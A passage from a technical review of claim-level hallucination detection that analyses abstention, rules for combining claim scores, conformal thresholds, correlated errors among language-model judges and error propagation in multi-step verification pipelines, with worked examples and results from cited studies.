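With repeated evidence, the predicted labels lowered balanced accuracy to about 0.44, worse than random guessing, and pushed F1 far below the 0.581 that the model reached with no labels. With aligned evidence, F1 fell only from 0.627 to about 0.60, perhaps because a wrong label is easy to notice next to a short, relevant passage. But people had still chosen those passages, so this result doesn't describe a fully automatic system.

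The prompts could also explain part of the difference. The published prompt for aligned evidence includes a warning not to trust the labels blindly, but the one for repeated evidence does not. If the runs with predicted labels used the same prompts, the warning could have made the model less likely to accept a wrong label when the evidence was aligned. The test was also small. The published percentages for the test split are consistent with 78 rumours. Excluding the unverified ones leaves 55, of which only 16 are false.

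Akhter and colleagues also conclude that a predictor does less damage if it abstains when unsure than if it commits to a wrong label, but their results don't support this. The graph neural network labelled 35.0% of sub-claims "unverified", compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-14B, and they describe this caution as a safety mechanism. With aligned evidence, the graph neural network led to a slightly lower score than Qwen3-14B, and its results varied more than three times as much between runs. With repeated evidence, it led to a score 0.008 higher, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

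The published error rates help explain why caution did not help. The table shows how each predictor handled every 100 sub-claims that the evidence could settle as true or false.

| Predictor | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 55.4 | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| Graph neural network | 41.7 | 25.0 | 33.3 |

The network gave about five fewer wrong labels than Qwen3-14B, but also about 14 fewer correct ones. When it answered, it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for Qwen3-14B, so it was not abstaining mainly on the sub-claims it would have got wrong. It identified only 3.9% of the false sub-claims, while Qwen3-14B identified 31.4%. These rates may be unreliable, because they imply that about 21% of the sub-claims were false, while the paper's description of the test split gives 8.7%.

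A weaker conclusion, that abstaining limited the damage from a poor predictor, could still be true. The network was much worse than Qwen3-14B at labelling sub-claims, with a macro-F1 of 45.8% against 56.9%, yet the final verdicts were almost as good with its labels as with Qwen3-14B's. But the two predictors differ in much more than how often they abstain, so a fairer test would vary the confidence below which a single predictor abstains.

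Roy Dipta and colleagues built abstention into the training of DecomposeRL. If the model answers "I don't know" to one of its own questions, the training scores only the quality of the question and does not penalise the missing answer. The final verdict must still be "supported" or "refuted". The researchers did not test whether allowing abstention in training improves accuracy.

Abstaining has a different effect in hallucination detection. The model that judged the rumours could treat "unverified" as missing information and rely on the other sub-claims, but a hallucination detector with the any-claim rule would flag a faithful text because of a single unnecessary abstention.

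## Combining claim verdicts into a judgement on the whole text

The fourth premise, that combining the claim verdicts does not multiply errors, does not hold under the any-claim rule, which flags the whole text if any claim is flagged. Averaging the verdicts avoids this but can hide a single false claim.

### Which question each rule answers

Suppose a verifier scores the four claims in the bridge answer from 0 to 1. It gives 0.95 to the opening date, 0.80 to the eight years of work, 0.95 to the cost, and 0.20 to the false claim about the estimate. The table shows the result of applying each rule to these scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ if the checker flags anything below 0.5.

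| Rule | Result | Verdict | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-claim rule | One claim fails | Flag | Does any claim fail? |
| Minimum | 0.20 | Flag | How well supported is the weakest claim? |
| Harmonic mean, $n/\sum(1/s_i)$ | 0.48 | Flag | How good is the support if weak claims count most? |
| Geometric mean, $(\prod s_i)^{1/n}$ | 0.62 | Pass | What score, given to every claim, would produce the same product? |
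| Arithmetic mean, $\sum s_i/n$ | 0.73 | Pass | What share of the claims is probably supported? |

Flagging a text when its lowest claim score is below the threshold is the same as applying the any-claim rule. The harmonic and geometric means fall between the minimum and the arithmetic mean, and one low score reduces them less as the number of claims grows. If all the other claims score 0.95, one false claim pulls the harmonic mean below 0.5 only if it scores below 0.21 in a text of four claims, 0.095 in a text of ten, or 0.05 in a text of twenty. For the geometric mean, the limit is 0.07 with four claims and less than 0.002 with ten.

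Hu and colleagues combined claim scores using the harmonic mean with a threshold of 0.5. They labelled a BingChat answer unsupported if annotators had marked even one of its claims as refuted. These answers average 352 tokens, so a checker could give the refuted claim a low score and still pass the answer. Conversely, a claim that merely lacks evidence lowers the score but does not change the label. Both mismatches may have made splitting answers into claims look worse on BingChat than it was.

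### How errors add up

Let $f$ be the probability that the verifier rejects a true claim, and $m$ the probability that it accepts a false one. Under the any-claim rule, a faithful text with $n$ claims passes only if the verifier accepts all of them. If its errors are independent, this happens with probability $(1-f)^n$, so the false-alarm rate for the text is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

A text with exactly one false claim passes only if the verifier misses that claim and accepts the other $n-1$. The probability of flagging it is therefore

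$$1-m(1-f)^{n-1}.$$

In some of these cases, the verifier correctly flags the text but for the wrong reason, because it missed the false claim and rejected a true one. This happens with probability $m\,[1-(1-f)^{n-1}]$. The table gives all three results in percent, with $m = 0.20$ and $f = 0.05$ in the last two columns.

| Claims | Faithful texts flagged, $f=0.01$ | Faithful texts flagged, $f=0.05$ | Texts with one false claim flagged | Flagged only for true claims |
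|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 80.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 22.6 | 83.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 40.1 | 87.4 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 18.2 | 64.2 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| 30 | 26.0 | 78.5 | 95.5 | 15.5 |

Recall rises with length even though the verifier gets no better at recognising the false claim. This verifier's balanced accuracy is 87.5% on single claims, but for whole texts with at most one false claim, it falls to about 74% at ten claims and 64% at twenty. To keep false alarms at 10% for a text with 30 claims, about the length of a FActScore biography, the verifier could reject at most 0.35% of true claims.

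An average behaves differently. If a share $p$ of the claims is really supported, the expected share that the verifier accepts is

$$p(1-f)+(1-p)m.$$

This formula does not include the number of claims, so with the same error rates, a text with 90% of its claims supported gets an expected score of 87.5% whether it has ten claims or a hundred. Errors only shift the score, and a researcher who knows $f$ and $m$ can undo the shift by subtracting $m$ and dividing by $1-f-m$. This makes the average suitable for comparing models over many answers.

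The average score is much less suitable for finding one error in one answer. For a text of twenty claims, the expected score is 95% if all the claims are true and 91.25% if one is false. But chance errors alone give the score of a text with no false claims a standard deviation of 4.9 points, which is larger than the 3.75-point difference, so no threshold on the average could separate the two cases well.

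### When errors are not independent

In practice, a verifier's errors tend to cluster. A verifier that misunderstands a technical document may wrongly reject several of its claims, and one badly chosen evidence passage can affect every claim that depends on it. For a given error rate per claim, clustering lowers the false-alarm rate of the any-claim rule, which flags a text if any of its claims is rejected, because several wrong rejections in one text still produce only one false alarm.

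Suppose one text in ten is hard, and the verifier rejects 32% of the true claims in hard texts but only 2% in the others. The average is still 5%. But for texts of ten claims, the false-alarm rate is 26% instead of 40%, because most of the rejections fall in the hard texts. If the verifier always rejected either all the true claims in a text or none, the false-alarm rate for texts would be 5%. If it never rejected more than one per text, the rate would be 50%. The same claim-level error rate can therefore produce very different results for whole texts, so developers have to measure those results directly.

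Dependence also affects recall. If the verifier accepts claims more readily in some texts than in others, it tends to miss the false claim in the same texts where it accepts all the true ones. A wrongly flagged true claim is then less likely to make up for the missed false one, and in the extreme case recall for a text of ten claims falls from 87.4% to 80%. The expected average stays the same, but individual scores vary more.

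### Weighting claims by potential harm

All these rules treat a wrong drug dose and a wrong publication year alike. Kartáč and colleagues consider this unsuitable for veterinary medicine, so VetScore has a model rate the harm each claim could cause if it were wrong and a vet relied on it. The ratings run from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient) and do not depend on whether the claim is correct. With $w_i$ as the rating and $v_i$ as 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other, the score for a set of claims is

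$$1-\frac{\sum_i w_i^{2.426}(1-v_i)}{\sum_i w_i^{2.426}}.$$

The researchers chose the exponent so that, if every rating were equally common, claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. A claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as one rated 1. For example, an answer might have one claim rated 5, one rated 2 and two rated 1. Its score is 0.13 if only the claim rated 5 (the most dangerous) lacks support, and 0.98 if only one of the claims rated 1 (the least important) does. An unweighted average would give 0.75 in both cases.

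The score is therefore the share of the potential harm that comes from claims the sources support. It can improve when the text adds more supported claims, even if a dangerous unsupported claim remains. VetScore also has a version without the denominator, which avoids this weakness by adding up the potential harm of the unsupported claims only. Both versions depend on the ratings, and a change from 4 to 5 raises a claim's weight by about 70%.

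### HallDetect

Oukelmoun and colleagues' detector, HallDetect, combines a geometric mean with a strict cutoff. It runs on a single consumer graphics card.

1. A language model with seven to nine billion parameters copies up to ten claims from the text, with an instruction not to correct or rephrase them.
2. The system divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks of different sizes.
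3. A small entailment model compares each claim with every chunk $k$. The claim's score is its best support minus its strongest contradiction, $\max_k P(\text{entailed}) - \max_k P(\text{contradicted})$, and the two can come from different chunks.
4. The hallucination score for the text is 1 minus the geometric mean of the claim scores. If any claim scores zero or less, the hallucination score is 1. The system flags a text at 0.5 or more.

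The paper illustrates this with a news story in which the mayor describes the benefits of a light-rail extension and a council member votes against it. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| Claim in the summary | Best support | Strongest contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the line. | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| The mayor opposed the expansion. | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
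| The new stations will have underground parking. | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

Either of the two negative scores is enough to flag the summary. But the claim about parking, which the story never mentions, scores below zero only because its contradiction score, though low, is higher than its support score. If the contradiction score had been 0.02, the claim would have scored 0.04. That would still be enough to flag a text with one other claim, scoring 0.89. With nine other claims at 0.89, the geometric mean would be 0.65 and the text would pass.

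The cutoff can also cause false alarms. A true claim fails if one chunk seems to contradict it more strongly than any chunk supports it. A text of ten claims requires up to 310 comparisons. According to the paper, the system's main bottleneck is pronouns separated from the names they refer to, which produce false contradictions.

Oukelmoun and colleagues compared HallDetect with its entailment model applied once to the whole article and summary. The table gives the results on QAGS-CNN/DM, a set of human-labelled news summaries. The last two columns give the published rates as counts per 100 summaries that contain a hallucination.

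| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.833 | 0.517 | 0.638 | 52 | 10 |
| HallDetect with Gemma-2-9B | 0.643 | 0.961 | 0.771 | 96 | 53 |
| HallDetect with Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 0.970 | 0.762 | 97 | 58 |
| HallDetect with Llama-3.1-8B | 0.580 | 1.000 | 0.734 | 100 | 72 |

HallDetect catches nearly all the hallucinations but raises five to seven times as many false alarms as the single pass. If half of the summaries contained a hallucination, its balanced accuracy would be between 64% and 71%, compared with 71% for the single pass. Its higher F1 could therefore come mostly from flagging summaries more readily. Another baseline, SelfCheck, doesn't split the text and only measures how much a summary differs from five newly generated ones. It had a recall of 0.98 to 1.00 and a precision of 0.53 to 0.58.

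A stricter operating point can't fully explain HallDetect's results on FalseSum, a set of summaries with deliberately inserted errors. Recall rose from 0.39 to between 0.86 and 0.95, while precision stayed close to the baseline's 0.57. Some part of HallDetect clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show that it was splitting the text into claims.

The one-pass baseline differs from HallDetect in that it doesn't split the summary into claims, processes the source as one piece, uses only the probability of entailment, and has no cutoff for contradictions. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of splitting the summary into claims from that of dividing the source into chunks. Chunking alone could matter a great deal, because the articles run to 700 or 800 words and the entailment model truncates long inputs, so the baseline may never have processed the end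 of some articles. A fair test would compare the whole summary with the same 31 chunks, use the same contrastive score, and set both thresholds to produce the same false-alarm rate.

### Setting the threshold for a target error rate

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to derive a threshold from labelled examples rather than using 0.5, which has no special connection to the error rate for whole texts. The method, conformal factuality, removes doubtful claims from an answer so that the remaining claims are all correct with a chosen probability $1-\alpha$.

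1. Collect $n$ answers, split each into claims, score the claims, and have people label them as true or false.
2. For each answer, record the highest score that any of its false claims received. A threshold above this value would have removed every false claim in the answer.
3. Sort these $n$ values from lowest to highest, and set the threshold just above the value at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
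4. In a new answer, delete the claims below the threshold and merge the rest into a text.

With 30 labelled answers and a target of 80%, the position is $\lceil 31\times 0.8\rceil = 25$. If the new answer comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its highest false score is equally likely to take any of the 31 ranks among them. That score therefore has a 25/31 chance, or about 81%, of being among the lowest 25, in which case the filter removes all the answer's false claims. For a target of 99%, the position would be 31, but there are only 30 values, so the method has to delete everything.

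This reasoning does not require the errors within an answer to be independent, because each labelled answer contributes one number that covers all its claims. A developer could use the same idea to limit the false alarms of the any-claim rule by recording the lowest claim score in each of 99 faithful texts and setting the threshold at the tenth-lowest of these scores. About 10% of similar faithful texts would then fail. The method doesn't guarantee how many hallucinations the checker would still catch.

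Mohri and Hashimoto tested their filter on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They scored a claim by how often it reappeared when GPT-4 answered the same prompt again. For biographies, the filter removed about half the claims and raised the share of answers with no false claim from less than a third to about 80%. For questions from Google users, it removed about a quarter of the claims and raised that share by about 15 percentage points. A variant that guarantees only a certain share of correct claims in each answer kept only slightly more claims.

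The guarantee is an average over possible sets of labelled examples. With the small sets in this experiment, results varied from set to set with a standard deviation of about nine points. The guarantee also depends on the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves after finding many errors in crowd workers' labels for earlier studies, while *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) describes experiments with labels from GPT-5-nano. With those labels, the guarantee is that GPT-5-nano would call the remaining claims correct.

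An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) measured how much this matters for systems that decide when to search for more evidence. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets and repeatedly split each set into 30 for setting the threshold and 30 for testing. The table shows GPT-6 Luna's results on Natural Questions, in percent. The last column combines the published figures.

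| Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported | All answers, counting empty ones as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 100 | 65.3 | 65 |
| 80 | 79.3 | 63.0 | 78.1 | 83 |
| 90 | 51.4 | 36.0 | 84.5 | 92 |
| 95 | 17.2 | 10.7 | 89.1 | 98 |

At the 95% target, the system meets its guarantee but leaves five out of six questions unanswered. Only 89% of the answers it gives are fully supported, because the guarantee covers all questions, not just the ones it answers.

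The number of true claims removed depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. Rehman and Yeh score a claim by its similarity to a retrieved passage, multiplied by the passage's similarity to the search query. Similarity is a weak test of truth, because a false claim such as "The bridge cost half the estimate" closely resembles a passage that says "twice the estimate". A few such claims among the labelled examples would raise the threshold and remove many true claims.

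Later methods try to preserve more of the answer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes claims less specific instead of deleting them, because deletion doesn't work for an answer with only one claim. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) applies the claim scores while sampling the answer, rather than deleting claims afterwards. Its answers were more useful than filtered ones, especially where the claims depended on one another.

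### False claims and answers with errors

The hallucination rates that AI companies report also depend on whether they count claims or answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives both results for ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

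The any-claim rule can produce this result. Suppose the older model makes ten claims per answer and 10% of them are false. If errors are independent, 65% of its answers contain at least one. If the newer model's false-claim rate is 23% lower, at 7.7%, but it makes 12 or 13 claims per answer, the share of answers with an error falls by only about 3%, to 63%. The ten claims and the 10% rate are invented, because the card gives only relative changes. The card's phrase "23% more likely" is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it implies that no more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct in these conversations, but it could also mean that false claims became 23% less common.

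OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives absolute figures for GPT-5 and older models. The last column of the table is an estimate of how many answers would contain at least one false claim if errors were independent and every answer had the average number of claims.

| Model | False claims | Answers with a major false claim | Correct claims per answer | Answers with any false claim, estimated |
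|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

The reported answer-level rates are far below the estimates, partly because they count only major errors. Errors may also cluster in a few answers, but the chart doesn't have enough information to separate the two effects. A slightly smaller share of o3's claims is false than of GPT-4o's, but more of o3's answers contain a major error, which is consistent with o3 making more claims. These differences are small, and the chart has no margins of error.

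Rehman and Yeh's results without filtering show a larger gap. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 87.6% of GPT-6 Luna's claims and 86.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's were supported. But 85.3% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were fully supported, compared with 66.8% of Llama's. Filtering usually removed either all or none of a GPT-6 Luna answer, so most of its answers probably contained only one claim. Each model also judged its own claims, so part of the difference could come from the judging.

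OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often an answer contains any error and how often the model repeats the specific error a user had reported, but it gives no error rate for individual claims. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but an answer-level rate can fall either because the claims are more accurate or because the answers contain fewer claims. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

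## Single points of failure and errors that pass between steps

The fifth premise is that the checker can catch a fault in one step before it affects the final verdict. This depends on how the steps connect and what information each one receives.

### Parts in series and redundant parts

Engineers call a part a single point of failure if the whole system fails whenever that part does. Parts in series must all work for the system to work. Redundant parts do the same job side by side, so the system works as long as one of them does. If part $i$ works with probability $r_i$ and failures are independent, the system works with probability

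$$R_{\text{series}}=\prod_i r_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad R_{\text{redundant}}=1-\prod_i(1-r_i).$$

Two parts that each work 90% of the time give 81% in series and 99% as redundant parts.

An end-to-end judge is a single point of failure. If it overlooks the word "half" in the bridge answer, no other step checks the estimate. Checking claims separately limits the effect of one wrong verdict, because a verifier that misjudges the claim about eight years of work can still judge the other three correctly. The any-claim rule removes part of this benefit, since one wrongly rejected claim flags the whole text.

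Checks on different claims back each other up only when a text contains several false claims, because catching any one of them is enough to flag the text. Only one of the four checks examines the estimate, so if it fails, the other three can't make up for it.

Splitting the text into claims also adds an extraction step before every check. In a typical pipeline, the verifier receives only the extracted claims, so if the extractor drops the estimate, no later step can detect that a fourth claim is missing.

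### Why a better verifier cannot make up for omissions

Suppose an extractor captures 90% of the false claims in a set of texts, and the verifier flags 90% of the false claims it receives. Of 100 false claims, the extractor misses ten and the verifier wrongly passes nine, so 81 are flagged. A judge that checks each text in one pass would do better if it caught more than 81% of the false claims.

The table shows how several changes would affect the result if all errors were independent and a flag from any part counted.

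| Change | False claims caught |
|---|---|
| None | 81.0% |
| Add a second verifier that also catches 90% | 89.1% |
| Replace the verifier with a perfect one | 90.0% |
| Add a judge that reads the whole text and catches 60% | 92.4% |

The whole-text judge is much weaker than either verifier, but it helps most because it also checks the claims that the extractor left out. Its false alarms would add to the pipeline's.

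Later steps can catch some extraction errors. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which describes a checker for medical answers, reports a manual review of 50 sets of extracted claims. The extractor split facts too finely in 12 sets, split them too little in 8, and invented a claim in 3. According to the paper, the verifier catches invented claims because the evidence doesn't support them. But the verifier can't distinguish these from unsupported claims in the answer itself, so under the any-claim rule, an invented claim would cause a false alarm on a faithful answer. The review's three categories do not include omissions, the one extraction error that the verifier cannot detect.

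A single point of failure can still be reliable. The veterinary audit by Kartáč and colleagues found no omissions, and correcting the faulty claim lists changed scores by only 0.006 on average across all 120 segments.

### Redundancy and shared errors

A second verifier helps only if it catches false claims that the first one misses. If each misses a share $m$ of the false claims and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

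$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

If two checks each miss 10% of false claims ($m = 0.10$), both miss 1% of false claims when their errors are independent, 4.6% when the correlation between their errors is 0.4, and 10% when they always miss the same claims.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the other (13% expected by chance). This agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In claim checking with only two possible verdicts, two verifiers that are both wrong always agree, so it matters most how often they are wrong about the same claim.

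Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for entailment judgements. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, and a label counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

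where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation. The nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and on a second dataset the panel did worse than the best model, at 77.7% against 84.2%. People disagree about some of these pairs, so a few of the shared errors may be defensible answers. But Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only about 7% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

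Two other studies found similar correlations on different tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judge configurations on labelling data for online shops. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers.

| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, entailment (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 configurations, shop data (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
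| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choosing answers (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three with three Gemini and five smaller open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading and smaller open-weight models was only 0.07, so the mixed panel had the largest effective number of independent votes. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because the weaker judges also added mistakes.

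### A second verifier in a medical pipeline

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on claim checking. GPT-5.4 answered questions about European heart guidelines without seeing them. GPT-4.1-mini then split the answers into claims and checked each against retrieved passages. The researchers audited all 606 claims it rejected on the first pass, and a doctor confirmed the hallucinations. Only 284 of the rejected claims were hallucinations, while 235 agreed with the guidelines and were wrongly rejected. The rest matched another source or a different version of the guidelines.

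GPT-5.4 then judged the same claims with the same prompt and passages. It repeated 113 of the 235 false rejections (48%) but rejected only 11 of 300 claims that the first verifier had accepted (4%). The two verifiers therefore often made mistakes on the same claims, perhaps because both received the same unhelpful passages.

The second verifier, GPT-5.4, was still useful. If the system had rejected a claim only when both verifiers did, precision would have risen from 47% to 61%, but the system would have lost 18% of the real hallucinations. GPT-5.4 also found errors that the first verifier had missed. When the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts, five were wrong, and GPT-5.4 had rejected three of them.

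Repeating the whole process seemed to help even more. A single run flagged 36% to 41% of the known hallucinations, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. But each run began with a newly written answer, so the verifier may have missed some hallucinations only because that run's answer didn't contain them.

### Using one model for every step

A developer may use one model to write the answer, extract the claims and verify them. Errors shared by extraction and verification do not lower the catch rate below the 81% in the worked example. They can raise it to as much as 90% if the extractor drops the same claims that the verifier would have missed, because the two losses then overlap.

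Having a model check its own work is risky. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on medical questions about images and had each model judge the wrong answers of all six. Each was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient the judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. If a pipeline uses the same model throughout, the verifier may accept a false claim for the same reason that the model wrote it.

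A fresh session or a new prompt may not be enough to avoid this. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that models found in separate review sessions. Sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions with different models. Changing the context given to the same model had no clear effect. The lower overlap between different models could also arise because some models find more problems than others, so the paper treats these figures as descriptive.

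### Letting later steps return to the original

A later step can repair an error only if it has the information to work out the right answer. In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this re-derivability, the extent to which a step can use the original problem to rebuild what it needs.

They tested it on 120 maths word problems with four open-weight models. One call extracted the facts, and further calls set up the calculation, computed the result and formatted the answer. In the strict pipeline, each step after the first received only the previous step's output. They also inserted a false intermediate result and a wrong answer after the first step, with and without giving the later steps the original problem. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns combine published ratios.

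| Model | One call | Strict pipeline | Strict pipeline, with fault | With fault, problem shown again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3 | 56.7 | 20.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 69.2 | 20.0 | 57.5 |
| Phi-4 | 77.5 | 83.3 | 19.2 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 36.7 |

Without any inserted fault, a single call beat the strict pipeline on three of the four models, and the difference on Phi-4 was not statistically significant. A shorter, three-step pipeline roughly matched the single call on all four.

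Showing the problem again recovered much of the loss from the fault. Most of the gain came from the first step that saw it, which raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 20.8% to 53.3%. Replacing the problem's words with blanks removed most of the benefit, so the benefit came mainly from the problem's content, not the prompt's length. Some of the gain was unrelated to the fault, because seeing the problem also raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 56.7% to 86.7% in the pipeline without a fault.

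Adding an inspector, an extra call that reviews the work, helped only if the inspector received the original problem. Without the problem, the inspector changed no answers on the two Qwen models, and it lowered the accuracy of a fault-free pipeline by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama. Passing along the output of all earlier steps did not help either, because that output contained the fault.

These results apply only partly to hallucination checking. Each step of a maths problem depends on the one before, so one wrong number can make the final answer wrong. Claims are more independent, so an error in one usually leaves the others intact. A verifier also receives evidence that the extractor has not altered, while the later steps of the strict maths pipeline received only the previous output. The researchers inserted a fault into every problem, whereas a good extractor makes few errors. The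 sizes of the losses are therefore a poor guide to how a claim checker would perform. The study also did not test tasks without a checkable answer.

A verifier that receives only a claim and the evidence can't detect what the extractor missed in the text being checked. A step that also receives that text can at least check for omissions, as CLATTER's single prompt and the reflection step both allow.

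*The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) reports a comparable pattern in fact-checking. Its baseline broke each claim into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, and looked for evidence for each slot. With Gemma2-9B on FEVER, a dataset of short claims, this lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. Checking the extracted evidence against the full claim raised it to 78.7%. Across the ten comparisons where slots had reduced accuracy, this step recovered 53% of the loss.

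The rigid slots caused most of the drop in performance. When Dey and Collomosse used atomic claims instead, Gemma2-9B reached 93.3% on FEVER, higher than without splitting. They also added a final verifier that could keep or overturn the verdict. It reduced errors in combining evidence but couldn't recover a person or event that the extractor hadn't selected.

### Splitting by function instead of by claim

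A checker can also divide the work by giving each model a different task on the same text. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) used this approach to audit a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The audit covered 2,989 questions for each of nine combinations of model and prompt. Every model received relevant passages from medical guidelines, so its errors did not come from a failed search.

Lynx-70B, a model trained to detect hallucinations, first passed or failed each whole answer. Ren describes it as sensitive but imprecise, with a precision of 0.36 to 0.57, because it also failed answers that were incomplete or that refused to help. GPT-5, from a different model family, then reread all the answers it failed and sorted them into categories. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations.

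For the version Ren chose to deploy, GPT-5 found 44 contradictions, 55 unsupported additions, 26 omissions and 7 refusals. The audit counted the contradictions and unsupported additions as 99 hallucinating answers, or 3.3%, and discarded the other 33 flags as false alarms. These counts imply that the detector's precision was about 75%, so the range Ren gives may come from a different sample.

The second step can remove false alarms but can't recover misses, because it checks only the answers that the first step flagged. To estimate the misses, Ren had GPT-5 judge 50 passed answers for each combination. For the deployed version, this raised the estimated rate of unfaithful answers from 3.3% to 23.1%. If the higher figure were right, the detector would have caught only about one in seven unfaithful answers.

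Ren considers these estimates unreliable because the samples were small and GPT-5 was strict about details missing from the three passages provided. One model went from the lowest rate before this correction (1%) to the highest after it (96%), apparently because its answers were the longest. But details missing from the passages do count as hallucinations under the definition used here. The audit therefore shows how a second model can correct a detector's flags, but the detector's recall remains in doubt.

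The correlations between providers cast doubt on Ren's argument that using different model families keeps the audit from sharing any blind spots with the models it examines. GPT-5 did have an advantage over a verifier in a typical claim pipeline because it could return to the full answer and the passages.

### When errors compound

Rewriting can make an error harder to detect. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, inserted 346 wrong numbers after the first step of a pipeline that researched, analysed, wrote and reviewed financial reports. GPT-4o, without access to the sources, flagged 72.0% of them in the first step's output but only 50.9% in the final report. Later steps could turn a wrong cost figure into a growth rate and then into part of a sentence about cost pressures.

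Checking and correcting numbers after every step left 16.2% of the errors in the final reports, compared with 58.4% for checking only at the end. But the final check couldn't correct the errors it found, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking early.

Acting on a wrong verdict can also create a new error. The pipeline tested by Masimov and colleagues rewrote rejected claims and checked the answer again, up to three times. The final answers still contained 49 real errors that the verifier rejected, 17 of which the rewriting had introduced. In some cases, the verifier had wrongly rejected a correct claim, and the model replaced it with a false one.

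Errors compound when a step treats the previous step's output as correct and has no way to check it. They stay contained when claims don't depend on one another and when a later step can return to both the text and the evidence. That step can then correct an invented claim or a wrong verdict. It can also correct an omission if it looks for content missing from the list of claims.

A whole-text judge can provide that second look, but it helps less if it tends to miss the same false claims as the pipeline. In the worked example, adding a judge that catches 60% of false claims raised detection from 81% to 92.4%, assuming the two miss claims independently. If their misses had a correlation of 0.4, detection would reach only 84.7%.

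## Omissions and relations that claim-by-claim checking misses

A checker could extract and judge every claim correctly and still pass a bad text. The text might leave out something important or connect true claims in a false way. Either case would challenge the sixth premise, that a text is faithful exactly when all its claims are.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

The most direct evidence on omissions comes from Zhang, who compared four single-call judge designs that differ in what the judge splits. In each design, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the answer to be judged. It labels the last of these "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported", and a correct but incomplete answer counts as partially supported.

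- Answer splitting lists the claims in the answer and looks for each one in the reference.
- The holistic judge applies a rubric that covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, and makes no list.
- Reference splitting lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the answer covers each one.
- The fourth design splits both.

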